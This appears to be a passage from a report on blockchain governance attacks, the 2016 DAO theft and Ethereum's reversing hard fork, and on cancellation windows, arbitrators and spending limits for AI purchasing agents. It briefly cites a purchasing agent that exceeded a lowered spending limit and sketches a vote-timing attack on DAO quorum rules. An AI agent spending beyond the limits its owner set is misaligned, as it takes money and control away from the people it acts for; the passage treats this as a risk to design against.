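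In early 2025, Compound also adopted an automatic extension for votes that reach the quorum late, described in ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025). This would have exposed the July attack, which had fewer than 120,000 votes in favour until the last half hour. But an attacker with 682,000 votes could cast just over 400,000 early to reach the quorum and keep 282,000 for the end. Opponents with 633,000 votes would think they were winning, and the quorum rule wouldn't extend the vote. Extending the vote whenever the leading side changes late would prevent this. Another DAO, Lido, accepts only opposing votes on the last day, which stops a late surge in favour but allows one against.

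Higher turnout makes every attack more expensive. Compound lent 250,000 COMP of voting power to eight active participants, and average turnout rose from 508,000 to 713,000. The lent votes could easily have defeated Proposal 289, but the programme came less than a week too late.

### How Ethereum reversed the DAO theft

The ether stolen from the DAO in June 2016 went into a new fund that locked it for at least 27 days. On the day of the theft, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) using this delay to block withdrawals from the DAO and its offshoots. Developers then found that the plan would expose the network to attacks that could overload it.

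They turned to a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that splits the network unless everyone adopts it. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan on 15 July. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in a list of DAO accounts to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. An online vote weighted by ether holdings would decide whether the most widely used software adopted the fork by default.

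The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether, including money that friendly hackers had rescued. He also reported that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who produced blocks at the time, had joined the fork. The rest could continue the original blockchain, where the theft had not been reversed. Their version became known as Ethereum Classic.

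In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) objected that Ethereum had promised applications that ran exactly as written. The group argued that if a majority could confiscate one person's ether because it disapproved of how they got it, no balance was safe. It also called the online vote unrepresentative, since the organisers had described it as unofficial until a day before using it. It further complained that the fork had no replay protection, so anyone could copy a payment signed for one blockchain and submit it on the other, where the same signature was valid. Exchanges and thousands of users lost money this way.

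The complaints about the vote and the missing protection are strong, because haste caused both problems. The objection of principle is harder to settle. Supporters returned money to people who had never agreed to lose it, and nobody had to join the new blockchain. But the reversal showed that an "unstoppable" contract depends on the people who run the network. The reversal worked because the ether was still locked in known accounts. If the thief had already spent it, a reversal would have taken money from whoever had accepted it in good faith. A buyer who loses 100 can't expect thousands of operators to change their software, so a small contract needs its own remedy.

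### Cancellation windows and arbitrators

For high-value deals between companies, Reid and colleagues recommend that contracts name an arbitrator, the evidence the arbitrator will accept, and a period for cancelling. They also suggest a delay before a deal takes effect, called a clearance period, and a written confirmation of the terms from both agents before they commit. These measures would have helped the company in their earlier example, whose purchasing agent exceeded a lowered spending limit. On the open internet, the two sides have to write these measures into the contract themselves.

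Reid and colleagues caution that arbitration works only at human speed. If a faulty agent places an order worth 100 every minute and its owner notices after eight hours, it has placed 480 orders worth 48,000. An arbitrator who spent an hour on each would need 12 working weeks. Named arbitrators therefore suit a few large deals, while small deals need a period in which the buyer can cancel without giving a reason and a limit on how much the agent can spend before a person checks its orders.

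### Choosing a window and a limit

Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are mistakes that would waste the full 100. The owner catches half of the remaining mistakes every six hours, and each hour of waiting costs the buyer 0.02. With a window of T hours before the seller starts work, the average cost per order is

2 × 2^(−T/6) + 0.02 × T.

| Window | Loss from missed mistakes | Cost of waiting | Total |
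|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 6 hours | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 12 hours | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 24 hours | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 48 hours | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The minimum is at about 21 hours. The owner also needs a margin in case someone bribes block producers to hold back the cancellation. At the prices given earlier, taking one unit as one euro, blocking a message for three hours and twenty minutes costs as much as the order. Adding this margin gives a window of about 24 hours.

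If cancelling is free, a rival could tie up a seller's capacity by placing orders it never meant to keep. If reserving capacity costs the seller 2 per order, a cancellation fee of 2 covers that cost. An honest buyer who cancels only mistaken orders would pay at most 0.04 per order on average if 2% of its orders are mistakes.

The limit depends on the longest time the owner might be away. Suppose the owner could be away for a 72-hour long weekend and can bear a loss of 1,000. An attacker who controls the agent could spend a 24-hour limit in full at the start, again after 24 hours and again after 48. When the owner returns, the first two batches have cleared and the third is about to. The limit should therefore be no more than a third of 1,000, which allows three datasets a day at 100 each and a worst loss of 900. Without a limit, an agent ordering every minute could commit 288,000 in the first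 48 hours. The escrow or wallet has to enforce the limit, because the attacker would otherwise raise it.

An order for 5,000 exceeds this limit, so the owner must approve it before the agent signs, and the contract should name an arbitrator. The best window grows from 21 to about 55 hours if waiting still costs 0.02 an hour, but stays at 21 hours if the cost of waiting rises in proportion to the order.
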